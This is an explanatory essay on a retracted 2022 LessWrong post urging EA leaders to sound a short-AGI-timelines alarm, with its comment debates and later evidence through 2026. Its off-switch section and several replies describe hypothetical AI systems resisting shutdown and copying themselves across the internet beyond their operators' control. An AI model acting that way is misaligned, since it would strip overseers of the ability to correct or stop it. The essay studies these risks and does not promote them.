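# "It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm" (2022) and the replies to it

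## What the post argued and what its author withdrew

*[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) is a post by the pseudonymous user Not Relevant on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. It was online by 8 April 2022, when a commenter on another thread linked to it. After a week of striking announcements from AI researchers, the author concluded that extremely dangerous AI might be three to seven years away and that the leaders of effective altruism should act at once. On 10 April the author added an apology at the top, withdrew the call to action and left the rest of the text up as a record.

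Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In 2022 it was a main funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. In the comments, Not Relevant reckoned that AI safety could straightforwardly spend at least $10 billion. "EA leadership" loosely means the heads of the movement's main funders and organisations. The only leader the post names is Holden Karnofsky, then of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

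Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. LessWrong's topic page *AI Timelines* distinguishes this from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after human-level AI exists. In this debate, "short timelines" means a substantial probability of AGI or extremely dangerous AI within about ten years. A "fast takeoff" is a rapid jump from roughly human to far superhuman ability, usually because the AI improves itself. Someone might expect one without the other, such as AGI in five years followed by decades of gradual change, or AGI in 2090 followed by superintelligence a week later.

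Not Relevant at first conflated short timelines with a fast takeoff. The original title referred to a fast takeoff, and one commenter quoted an early wording that called it "quite likely" that a takeoff had begun and that AGI was two to five years off. Another commenter would not use the term until AI systems were substantially speeding up AI research. The author agreed, changed the title and admitted the mistake in a footnote, but still asks readers near the end how likely they think it is that a fast takeoff is under way. The author also changed "quite likely" to "very possible (>30%)", two to five years to three to seven, and "AGI" to "extremely dangerous levels of capability". People argued over this later version, which is weaker than the first and harder to score because the author gave no test for "extremely dangerous".

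### The fire alarm

The phrase "fire alarm" already had a particular meaning on LessWrong, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing about it, even when the smoke made them cough. In later variations, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react.

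Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

Yudkowsky argued that AGI will never have such an alarm. There may be signs that it is close, but people will always be able to dispute them, because an impressive result can mean either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than anyone thought. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, observers learned mostly that a machine could play superb chess without general techniques. Experts also don't reliably foresee breakthroughs. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible,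 and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were making the same kind of error by judging the distance to AGI from how hard their own work felt with the tools they had. At one conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

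Yudkowsky's essay describes what late warning signs of AGI might look like. A flood of papers would report frightening cognitive feats at an increasing pace, until even sober people suggested that AGI might be fifteen years away. Yudkowsky called this scenario implausibly specific, but the week that alarmed Not Relevant, the post's author, fits it rather well, as does the dispute that followed.

If Yudkowsky was right, no set of results could serve as the alarm, so it is odd to ask anyone to pull it. Not Relevant never addressed this directly, and the commenter who eventually linked to Yudkowsky's essay was surprised that nobody had done so earlier. But the post contains something like an answer. In it, Not Relevant asks who in EA has the standing to raise the alarm and whose evidence that person relies on. When a reader found the case for near-term danger thin, Not Relevant replied that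 the post was "a coordination mechanism" for people who already agreed, not really an attempt to persuade doubters. Yudkowsky had given fire alarms the same purpose, and in the post's version trusted leaders would sound the alarm.

### The argument

Set out as premises, with the comments filling some gaps, Not Relevant's case runs as follows.

1. In a single week, researchers announced several results (among them Google's language model PaLM) that supply many of the parts of an agent capable of long-term decisions.
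2. There is a better than 30% chance that growing computing power and the priorities of AI organisations will make such systems extremely dangerous within three to seven years, which means between April 2025 and April 2029.
3. Nobody knows how to build an AI system that accomplishes goals and will not prevent people from turning it off.
4. Most AI researchers do not believe in AGI and so have not thought this problem through. Somebody, somewhere, will therefore probably build such a system anyway.
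5. EA should switch collectively to advocacy among AI experts, with the aim of restricting the use of very large amounts of computing power.

The first two premises are a forecast, the next two are reasons to fear what it predicts, and the last is advice. Much of the confusion in the thread came from treating them as one claim. A reader can believe the danger is real but think the dates are far too early, or expect AGI by 2029 but think advocacy is the wrong response. One commenter held roughly the second view, leaning towards short timelines but preferring direct work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and on the culture of AI labs.

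Not Relevant gave no model for the forecast. Asked what was surprising about the papers, the author said that they showed a large part of what something like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would need to work in the real world. The author thought stitching the parts together would almost certainly not work immediately, but gave it a more than 30% chance of working after about five years of parallel research. In the post, the author also said readers were free to treat all this as one person's miscalibrated update.

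The advice also changed in response to a comment. The post first called for mass public advocacy. A commenter objected that public opinion moves slowly and that decision-makers matter more when time is short. Not Relevant replied that the intended audience had been AI researchers, including those outside the leading labs, and the edited text calls for "mass public within-expert advocacy". Not Relevant expected researchers who understood the danger to want limits, since none of them would want somebody else to release an agent with internet access and no reliable off switch. Cloud companies could then refuse to rent chips to customers whose code nobody had checked. Not Relevant also claimed that a false alarm would do little harm, because AI would visibly change society within three years whether or not catastrophe came.

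It is unclear how much the post's advice depended on its forecast. Not Relevant told one sceptic that the recommended actions made sense even at a 30% chance. Another sceptic put the three-to-seven-year scenario at about 10%, and Not Relevant replied that global coordination had to start as soon as possible even if the world had fifteen years. On that view, the advice depends mainly on the danger claim. But in the post, Not Relevant also asked people close to EA's leaders to get in touch about what to do "within the next few weeks/months", and that urgency makes sense only if the dates are roughly right.

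### The off switch

The danger claim rests on an old argument about goals. Suppose a system will reach its goal with probability *p* if it keeps running, and with a lower probability *q* if somebody turns it off. Then any action that cuts the chance of shutdown by *d*, without otherwise hurting its chances, raises the probability of success by *d*(*p* − *q*). The content of the goal hardly matters, as long as *p* is larger than *q*. A system that chooses whatever best serves its goal, taken literally, will therefore tend to protect itself even if it has no fear of death.

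The second step of Not Relevant's argument was that a system with internet access could copy itself widely, and there is "no off button for the internet". Engineers have always made complicated things work by trial and error, which they cannot do with a system they cannot stop. They would therefore have to get the reward function (the score that the system learns to maximise) right the first time, and nobody knows how to write a perfect one. The author promised to pay $1,000 for any objection that others had not already refuted.

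The most direct objection in the thread was that no existing AI had resisted being shut down. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, has in some sense the goal of winning, but it does not resist shutdown, and the commenter thought it obvious that even a very advanced version would not. It is hard to say what turning off a language model would mean, because separate runs share no memory. Perhaps "goals" in this sense are the wrong way to think about AI systems.

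Another commenter accepted the point about AlphaZero, explaining that it plans with a simulator supplied by its designers, which contains only the game. Shutdown is not among the outcomes it can plan for, so there is no chance of shutdown for it to reduce. But its successor, MuZero, learns its own model of its environment from the games it plays or from records of past games, and some of those games may have stopped early. A third participant doubted that this mattered, because MuZero's reward depends only on the state of the game, and found it hard to see how an interruption could become a signal.

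The reply was that interruptions can affect what a system learns even when developers delete every interrupted game from the data. The system would then have seen many positions that come just before an interruption and none that come after. A cautious planner that is uncertain what follows an interruption, and has known good moves available, might avoid being shut down without ever having learned what shutdown is.

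The premise that self-protection follows from "most conceivable goals" is too broad if it covers AlphaZero. It looks much stronger for systems that learn a model of a world that includes their own operators and then plan within that model. This exchange was theoretical, and a commenter who took the danger seriously said that most work on the subject had been too. The commenter wished for an experiment in which an agent tried to preserve itself.

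One commenter suggested that, if language models were going to form the core of future AGI, developers could train them on statements that they should turn off when authorised humans want them to. The commenter gave this perhaps a 20% chance of working by luck. A critic answered that the word "should" in a training text has nothing to do with what a system optimises for, and that at best the AI would repeat "I should turn off" as it killed everyone. Not Relevant was more receptive, and allowed that aligning roughly human-level AI under controlled conditions might not be impossible, but still worried that somebody would retrain the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, and that the statements would then stop affecting its behaviour. This was a real concession, because in the post Not Relevant had said that nobody knows how to build a safe goal-directed system.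 The worry in the comments is closer to the view that careless developers will not follow a safe method even if careful ones find it. That risk depends less on an unsolved technical problem and more on how many organisations can build such systems, which helps to explain why Not Relevant cared so much about limits on computing power.

### The retraction

The post drew a lot of attention and divided its readers. At one count it had 117 karma from 124 votes. Karma is LessWrong's vote score, which gives more weight to established users' votes. A commenter said posts usually get about two points per vote, so a ratio below one meant that many people had voted this post down.

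On 9 April, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) called the forecast strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet against it, partly because they worried that EA's leaders might act hastily. Not Relevant replied there with regret, saying that the original post "was not constructive" and that the bet offer was an example of constructive dialogue.

In an edit dated 10 April at the top of the post, Not Relevant called it rash and ill-conceived, said it lacked clearly defined goals, and explained that it had really been an attempt to express exasperation at the week's news. Not Relevant added that sounding the alarm was unlikely to produce the calculated, concerted effort that successful coordination would need. It was also not clear, Not Relevant wrote, that AGI built in the way the post described would "FOOM" (the forum's slang for explosive self-improvement),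 which was the main thing such an alarm would be about. Replying to a critic who put the chance of a current fast takeoff below 1%, Not Relevant wrote that the retraction did not mean agreement with those odds, but was a response to the complaint that the post named no event by which anyone could judge it and was vague about the possible downsides of a failed alarm.

The author, Not Relevant, explicitly stood by the probability of roughly human-level AGI and the view that the week's news had shortened timelines across the machine-learning world. Not Relevant weakened the claim about danger but did not withdraw it, suggesting in the comments that if AGI turned out to be this straightforward, that might even be evidence against superintelligence following quickly. Even without a sudden leap, the author argued, large clusters of AGIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann could still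 do civilisation-ending damage.

Readers outside the forum could easily miss this distinction. *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*, a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported that the author had "retracted the argument" and joked that LessWrong was one of the few places where people could shame you for not being Bayesian enough. The blogger was more interested in the general problem that strong action against a pandemic works best early, when it is hardest to justify. A dangerous AI might likewise seem under control until it leaked onto the internet, so the blogger asked what signals people should watch for. Yudkowsky had said in 2017 that no signal would settle the matter. Not Relevant still thought that one week of papers had come close enough to settling it to justify a forecast of better than 30%.

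## Did the AI results of April 2022 support the forecast?

*[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* links to three announcements by Google researchers about PaLM, a language model; SayCan, a kitchen robot system; and Socratic Models, a way of making existing AI models work together. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out the same week.

### The four results

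PaLM learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word. It had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), published on 4 April, reported that it beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard English-language tasks after seeing only a few examples of each. It also solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, when the examples showed the reasoning step by step. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on 7,500 such problems and used an external calculator. Children aged nine to twelve average 60%. PaLM could explain jokes that were not on the web, and its scores were still rising steadily as the model got larger.

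SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), used a language model to choose actions for a one-armed robot on wheels. Asked to help with a spilled drink, a language model alone may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. SayCan therefore combined the language model's probability that a skill was a sensible next step with a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would succeed at it from its current position. It multiplied the two for each of the robot's skills, carried out the skill with the highest product, added it to the plan and repeated until "done" scored highest. In the paper's revised version of August 2022, with PaLM as the language model, the robot planned 84% of 101 instructions correctly in a mock kitchen and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen it carried out 60%, and 47% of the instructions that needed the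 most steps.

*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian et al., 2022) combined existing models without further training. An image model puts what it detects into words, a speech model transcribes the sound, and a language model reasons over the resulting text. Adding speech in this way to a system that matched videos with captions raised the share of correct first choices from 40.3% to 44.7%. The researchers also turned first-person video into a written log, which the language model could use to answer questions such as why the person wearing the camera had gone to the front porch. The robot experiments were simulated, using blocks and bowls, and people had written the templates through which the models exchanged text.

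The DALL-E 2 paper has the least to do with agents. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes one network that turns a caption into a list of numbers representing an image's content, and another that turns those numbers into a picture. Judges found DALL-E 2's pictures more diverse than those of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI system, 70.5% of the time, and about equally photorealistic. DALL-E 2 struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and with writing legible signs.

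### From parts to an agent

Not Relevant explained the inference most clearly in reply to a commenter who pressed for it, suggesting that readers list the pieces needed to build EfficientZero "with language as the latent space" and ask which of them the past week had not shown to work. EfficientZero is a 2021 descendant of MuZero that learns Atari games from about two hours of play. It compresses the screen into an internal code (the latent space), predicts how that code will change after each possible move, and searches those predictions for a good plan. Not Relevant thought sentences could replace the code. Socratic Models would turn sights and sounds into sentences, PaLM would supply the knowledge and reasoning, and something like SayCan would tie the plan to what a body can do. Not Relevant thought the result would be roughly equivalent to a dog without the physical control, and that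 nobody could predict what another thousandfold increase in scale would add.

This was the basis for putting the chance of a working combination within about five years above 30%. Not Relevant never explained the steps from the parts to that estimate, at first for lack of time. One commenter found that hard to believe given the stakes, and said a write-up could be critical for the whole movement. Not Relevant then said the case was "a bit of an infohazard" (information that does harm by spreading) and did not want to give irresponsible readers a research plan. The worry may have been sincere, but it left readers unable to check how the list of parts led to the estimate.

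The weakest item on the list was learned prediction of what each action will lead to, which is central to EfficientZero. SayCan estimated whether a skill would succeed, not what the kitchen would look like afterwards, and if a skill failed, the system might never detect the failure. A week was also too short a period for measuring progress. One commenter pointed out that announcements tend to cluster before the major AI conferences, though another found no deadline that clearly explained this cluster.

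The general idea has still held up well. Within the five years that Not Relevant had allowed, language models became the core of agents that plan and act. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, described how Anthropic's Claude Code and similar agents were carrying out long software tasks on their own. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and connecting separate models was not the main method.

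### Fields with little data

The most detailed objection in the thread came from the commenter aog, who put the chance of AGI within ten years below 10%. aog agreed that PaLM pointed to faster progress in language, but thought success there might not carry over to the many fields where data is sparse. aog preferred Holden Karnofsky's estimates for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. aog thought even these dates were a little early.

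The SayCan experiments contain a small test of this objection. When Ahn and colleagues replaced an older language model, FLAN, with PaLM, correct plans rose from 70% to 84% and successful executions from 61% to 74%. They then added tasks involving drawers. The system planned all 21 requests correctly but carried out only a third of them, because the motor skills failed when chained together. The language model's training on web text did not make up for the robot's lack of practice.

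Much the same thing happened on a larger scale in 2025. OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", had made large gains in mathematics and coding, and many people in the industry hoped these gains would carry over to messier work. According to 80,000 Hours, they mostly did not. The gains did not enable the models to book a flight or organise an event, and progress on such tasks came from training on them specifically.

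So aog was right that skill at one kind of task does not automatically carry over to others. But this was a weaker reason to expect long timelines than it seemed, because companies could keep training models on one kind of task after another. The ten-year period ends in April 2032, so nobody can score the 10% estimate yet.

aog also remarked on never having met anyone outside EA who seriously believed that superintelligent machines could take over the world within decades. Another commenter named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the signatories of a 2015 open letter. aog replied that the letter mentions no dates and that few of its signatories seemed to have particularly short timelines. This was a fair distinction, because many people worried about AI without expecting it soon.

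### Surveys and crowd forecasts

aog cited a 2015 survey of machine-learning researchers led by Katja Grace. Its aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2060, where high-level machine intelligence means roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A straight line between those two points gives about 15% by 2029, half of Not Relevant's figure, and nearly 20% by 2032, which would make the researchers less sceptical than aog.

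A commenter called FeepingCreature replied that 2015 "feels decades ago", since it was before even the first GPT, and expected a new survey to give a median well before 2060. Readers, including aog, upvoted this heavily. After the research group AI Impacts published its 2022 survey, aog reported that the median was 2059, only two years earlier than the median in the 2016 survey. aog gave the number surveyed as 4,271, but that seems to be how many researchers AI Impacts contacted, not how many answered. aog thought that the field was wrong, but that its opinion mattered, as did everyone's failure to predict that opinion.

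That was a good point against FeepingCreature at the time, but AI Impacts' next survey, from late 2023, weakened it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues' paper on that survey, gave a median of 2047. This was about twelve years earlier than the median from the 2022 survey, little more than a year before, although researchers' estimate had hardly changed in the six years up to 2022.

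Another objection was that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had hardly moved despite the week's news. Not Relevant replied that the crowd's average might take months to reflect the news. Others disputed that the forecasts had hardly moved. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, so on a question with *n* forecasters, about √*n* new predictions are enough to shift the result substantially. This question had 298 forecasters, so 17 or 18 new predictions would be enough. Almost that many had arrived during the week, and the median had gone from 2043 to 2039. The same forecast gave a probability of about 25% by April 2029, the end of Not Relevant's window. One user warned against reading much into either figure, since Metaculus is closer to a poll than to a market and the question had attracted only three comments in a month.

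The definition of general AI affected Metaculus forecasts far more than the week's news did. A forum user replying to *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (Evan_Gaensbauer, 2022) listed the site's figures for 20 April. The median was 2032 for "weakly general AI", with a 25% chance by 2026, and 2045 for general AI in a stricter sense, with a 25% chance by 2032. Someone could therefore cite Metaculus for or against Not Relevant's forecast, depending on which definition they chose.

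By the start of 2025, the Metaculus median for strong AGI had come forward to July 2031, but by January 2026 it had slipped to November 2033. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons for the slip. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement had apparently come from giving them longer to think, which costs money on every use, and companies could not keep multiplying that time. Reinforcement learning was also proving very inefficient, since a model may write hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. Then, on one day in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that was much better at long, multi-step tasks, and experts shortened their timelines again.

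80,000 Hours concluded that the mood in AI swings more than the technology changes, and suspected that each of these swings had gone too far. That is a reasonable criticism of forecasting from one week of papers. But even at a gloomy moment, the crowd's median forecast was November 2033, more than eleven years earlier than its April 2022 forecast of 2045. The crowd had moved a long way towards the post's dates, as Not Relevant had suggested it would.

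### Borrowed skill and long sums

Two further objections concerned what language models could ever learn. One commenter thought that the models borrowed a great deal of intelligence from humans and would not gain skills that people lacked and had never demonstrated. Another said that language models failed on sums longer than those they had seen in training, and that GPT-3 was barely better at this than GPT-2. This commenter was "pretty confident" that neither larger models nor new design tricks would lead to AGI, but had no idea how hard the limits would be to remove. They thought there might be a long AI winter, or one big paper might remove the limits overnight.

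Not Relevant partly accepted the first objection and said that the papers were better evidence for roughly human-level AI than for an intelligence explosion beyond it.

The arithmetic problem was real, but developers could work around it. A model that writes out its steps does not have to do a long sum in one go, and the system that PaLM overtook on GSM8K was already using a calculator. The objection about borrowed skill has held up less well. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own attempts, so it does not need a human demonstration of each solution. Several researchers told 80,000 Hours that this had raised the limit of what models can do. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long the models had to think, while newer ones often complete tasks that would take a person several hours. AI systems have since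 proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

Part of the objection remained valid at least into early 2026. Unlike people, AI models did not get better at a job over their first few months from a handful of examples.

### What happened to Bio Anchors

Many of the longer timelines of 2022 relied on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report (Bio Anchors), which put AGI around the 2050s. aog had written separately that their own timelines were longer than the report's. A machine-learning researcher in the thread thought the report's date was too late, because people can lose large parts of their brains and remain generally intelligent. This researcher had once expected AGI in 60 to 90 years, shortened that estimate after AlphaGo and again after GPT-2, and by 2022 saw an 80% chance of AGI in the next 2 to 15 years.

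Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and when developers would have that much. The answer depends on how fast "effective compute" grows, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of the model, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Between 2020 and 2025 it grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

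Small differences in a growth rate compound quickly. Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, covering that distance takes 12 / log₁₀ *g* years, or about 22 years for *g* = 3.6 and about 12 years for *g* = 10.7.

Cotra was close on spending and chip prices. The large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% the model assumed. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, adjusted its figure downwards, and acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least work. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard, new problems than on old ones where researchers have already made the easy gains. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model in 2025, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

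This removes much of the support for a date in the 2050s. It doesn't show that Not Relevant had seen what Cotra missed, because the post credited Moore's law and organisations' priorities and did not mention better algorithms.

### AI research in 2026

In 2022, one commenter declined to talk of a fast takeoff until AI was substantially speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure that effect. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration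 to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it does not settle aog's doubt about messier fields.

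Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had nevertheless moved many people towards shorter timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Cotra's Bio Anchors model had given a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as those now common. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

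Others expect a longer wait, but one that would have seemed short in 2022. Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two longtime sceptics, now thought AI that could replicate a human worker was probably about ten years away. They had previously thought it was decades away or might never come. Moderates inside the leading AI companies held similar views. Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mostly from people who expect the present approach to fail.

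### Why nobody can score "extremely dangerous"

Not Relevant's forecast runs until April 2029, but the bigger problem in judging it is that it sets no test for "extremely dangerous". One critic said in 2022 that this left the author "baseball fields worth of wiggle room".

Whether a model counts as "extremely dangerous" depends on how the phrase is read. In its second report of November 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The July models were therefore not extremely dangerous if the phrase means likely to cause a catastrophe, but perhaps were if it means able to speed up the building of more powerful successors.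 If the phrase refers to misuse, or to systems that resist shutdown, different evidence would be needed.

Even with a precise definition of "extremely dangerous AI", reaching the end of April 2029 without such AI would not refute the forecast, because Not Relevant gave that outcome a chance of up to 70%.

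## Was a call to alarm the right response?

Even if Not Relevant's 30% forecast was sound, dropping EA's other plans and sounding an alarm could have been a mistake. Much of the thread under *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* is about the advice rather than the dates, and Not Relevant posted the retraction notice in reply to several critics of the advice.

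### An alarm without a plan

One commenter had spent time close to EA's leaders and was also upset by the week's news. This commenter feared that if EA tried to run an alarm, it would use up its influence on a complicated scheme with no real chance of working, and might lose its ability to think carefully. The commenter offered to argue for any strategy that looked likely to succeed, but nobody in the thread proposed one.

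Someone else argued that waiting was risky too, because if the general public started protesting against AI labs first, researchers might see AI risk as a cause for people with less education and different politics, and stop listening. Another reader doubted that such protests would start soon, since only about 10% of the public was strongly opposed to AI development and opinion usually turns against a technology only after a disaster.

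Besides asking cloud companies to check their customers' code, Not Relevant wanted to monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could quietly assemble a data centre's worth of computing power. Not Relevant also wanted experts to learn about the danger, and reckless AI development to carry the kind of stigma that human experimentation does. Not Relevant thought all this would "easily" gain a decade. But these were goals, and Not Relevant didn't specify who would approach which officials or companies, or what they would ask for first.

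Another critic worried that if the alarm worked, governments would rush to look as if they were doing everything they could. The critic expected this to lead to badly aimed bans and to shift power from AI researchers to agencies that EA could not influence. Not Relevant conceded that this was a real risk and urged people to coordinate centrally before acting. That advice is sensible but hard to combine with an alarm, which is meant to get many people moving at once.

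One commenter also feared that people would believe AI was about to become enormously powerful but not that it was very hard to control, and would conclude that they should build it first. Not Relevant, who wrote the post, replied that the sharpest people in AI already knew about the first part, so EA might as well tell them about the second. Not Relevant then added, in brackets, that it was "undoubtedly the better choice" to express no public opinion on timelines while letting private knowledge guide one's actions. This comes close to giving up the idea of a short-timelines alarm.

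Several commenters thought short timelines called for working directly with the organisations that would build AGI. One suggested that safety researchers could consult for DeepMind and OpenAI for free, and another that EA could pay the labs to hire more of them. Someone who had talked to the labs' safety teams replied that the teams lacked talent more than money, and proposed free training courses. Not Relevant objected to relying on the labs because some would not even take a meeting, and asked whom one would call at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Good relations with two Western companies are not enough if the danger is that someone somewhere will build a system that nobody can switch off.

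*[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* suggested that Holden Karnofsky sound the alarm, and a commenter on the post quoted an interview in which he declared a conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was the president of the AI company Anthropic, and they held equity in it. "I'm as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be with this organization," he said. Limits on computing power might have held Anthropic back or shielded it from new rivals, so people could have questioned his motives whichever way he decided. An alarm depends on trust in the person who sounds it, so the conflict mattered even though it is no evidence that he would have judged badly.

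### Would the United States and China stop?

Not Relevant thought that both Washington and the Chinese Communist Party base their policies on what their experts tell them, and that experts mostly change their minds when their colleagues do. If both governments took the danger seriously, anyone else would find it very difficult to get enough chips.

A critic replied that this meant asking two rivals to give up a potentially unlimited advantage. Countries had partly managed such restraint with nuclear and biological weapons, but only after building a massive oversight system based on physical evidence and control of materials. Nothing like that existed for AI, and building the nuclear system had taken longer than Not Relevant's forecast allowed.

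Another commenter thought that matching the success of nuclear non-proliferation would not be enough. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and at least four of them got them despite the aims of the non-proliferation regime. A similar record with AGI would mean four unwanted deployments, and deploying AGI is itself dangerous.

Not Relevant drew the opposite lesson from the same history. Eight of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have never used one, and none has used one since the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957. When only a few states have the weapons, the prospect of mutual destruction deters their use. An unaligned AGI would kill whoever deployed it, so a country would gain nothing by breaking an agreement and would do so only if it misunderstood the danger.

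The best reply in this exchange was that countries would race to build powerful systems just short of uncontrollable AGI, because these could speed up science and strengthen their armies, and because they would fear a rival getting there first. Not Relevant agreed that nobody could persuade countries to forgo such systems and that this race was inevitable, but thought it much less dangerous than a race for uncontrollable AGI.

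This concession weakens the author's case a good deal, because an agreement would then depend on everyone knowing where the useful systems end and the deadly ones begin. The critic asked how developers could know, and remarked that large institutions already prefer not to kill themselves. Not Relevant replied that the alignment problem was a mathematical truth and not a political opinion, so developers who understood it would want to work out the boundary for themselves, with scientists' help. But a government may well take the risk if it puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent and expects its rival to press on. Not Relevant also noted that the deterrent weakens as researchers get closer to solving alignment, so partial progress on safety could make racing more attractive.

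### Crying wolf

The post had dismissed the risk of crying wolf, arguing that AI would visibly change society anyway. A critic replied that crying wolf is always a risk. Plenty of inventions change society, the critic argued, and predicting that is very different from giving a 30% chance of catastrophe. Because the forecast came with no test, the forecaster could later call almost any outcome basically correct. The critic thought that nothing catastrophic would happen soon in the vast majority of possible futures, and that EA might then have wasted its money and reputation.

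Not Relevant was right that the changes would be hard to miss. ChatGPT came out within eight months, and by April 2025 nobody would have looked foolish for having said that AI was about to matter. But the critic had the better argument about credibility. A movement that had warned governments of extreme danger by 2029 would have to explain itself if the danger had not appeared by then, however useful chatbots had become. The loss of credibility would do the most harm if the danger was real but came later, because people would have stopped listening by the time it approached. A checkable forecast would at least make clear what the movement had got wrong, though it would not remove that risk. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer of a bet was partly an attempt to supply such a forecast.

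A rough calculation, offered only as an illustration, separates the forecast from the other things in dispute. Let *p* be the probability that timelines are short, *B* the benefit of the alarm if they are, and *C* its cost if they are long. The alarm is worth sounding only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The benefit has to be more than about 2.3 times the harm at *p* = 30%, and more than nine times the harm at *p* = 10%, which is one sceptic's figure. Neither ratio looks hard to reach if the benefit is a better chance of human survival.

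But *B* depends on whether the alarm achieves anything. Suppose a successful campaign would be worth *V* and has a 5% chance of success, so that *B* = 0.05*V*. For the alarm to be worthwhile, *V* then has to be at least about 47 times *C* at *p* = 30%, and 180 times *C* at *p* = 10%. The lack of a plan therefore mattered a great deal. Someone who values survival enormously might accept those odds, but should then compare the alarm with other ways of using the same influence. Quiet work with labs and governments is better if it has a 10% chance of achieving the same thing with the same downsides. And if the most likely result of an alarm is harmful policy, *B* could be negative, which would make the alarm a bad idea at any value of *p*.

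Not Relevant's best defence was about *C*. If coordination had to begin at once even with fifteen years left, an early start would do little harm under long timelines and might even help.

### What Open Philanthropy already believed

The post assumed that EA's leaders had not absorbed how soon AGI might come. In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a harsher version of this charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy had assumed a median of about thirty years to AGI and a chance of ruin below 10%, and that these badly reasoned estimates had controlled its funding and crowded out saner views. He asked insiders to prove him wrong with evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines had real power over the organisation's money or publicity, not just the freedom to disagree.

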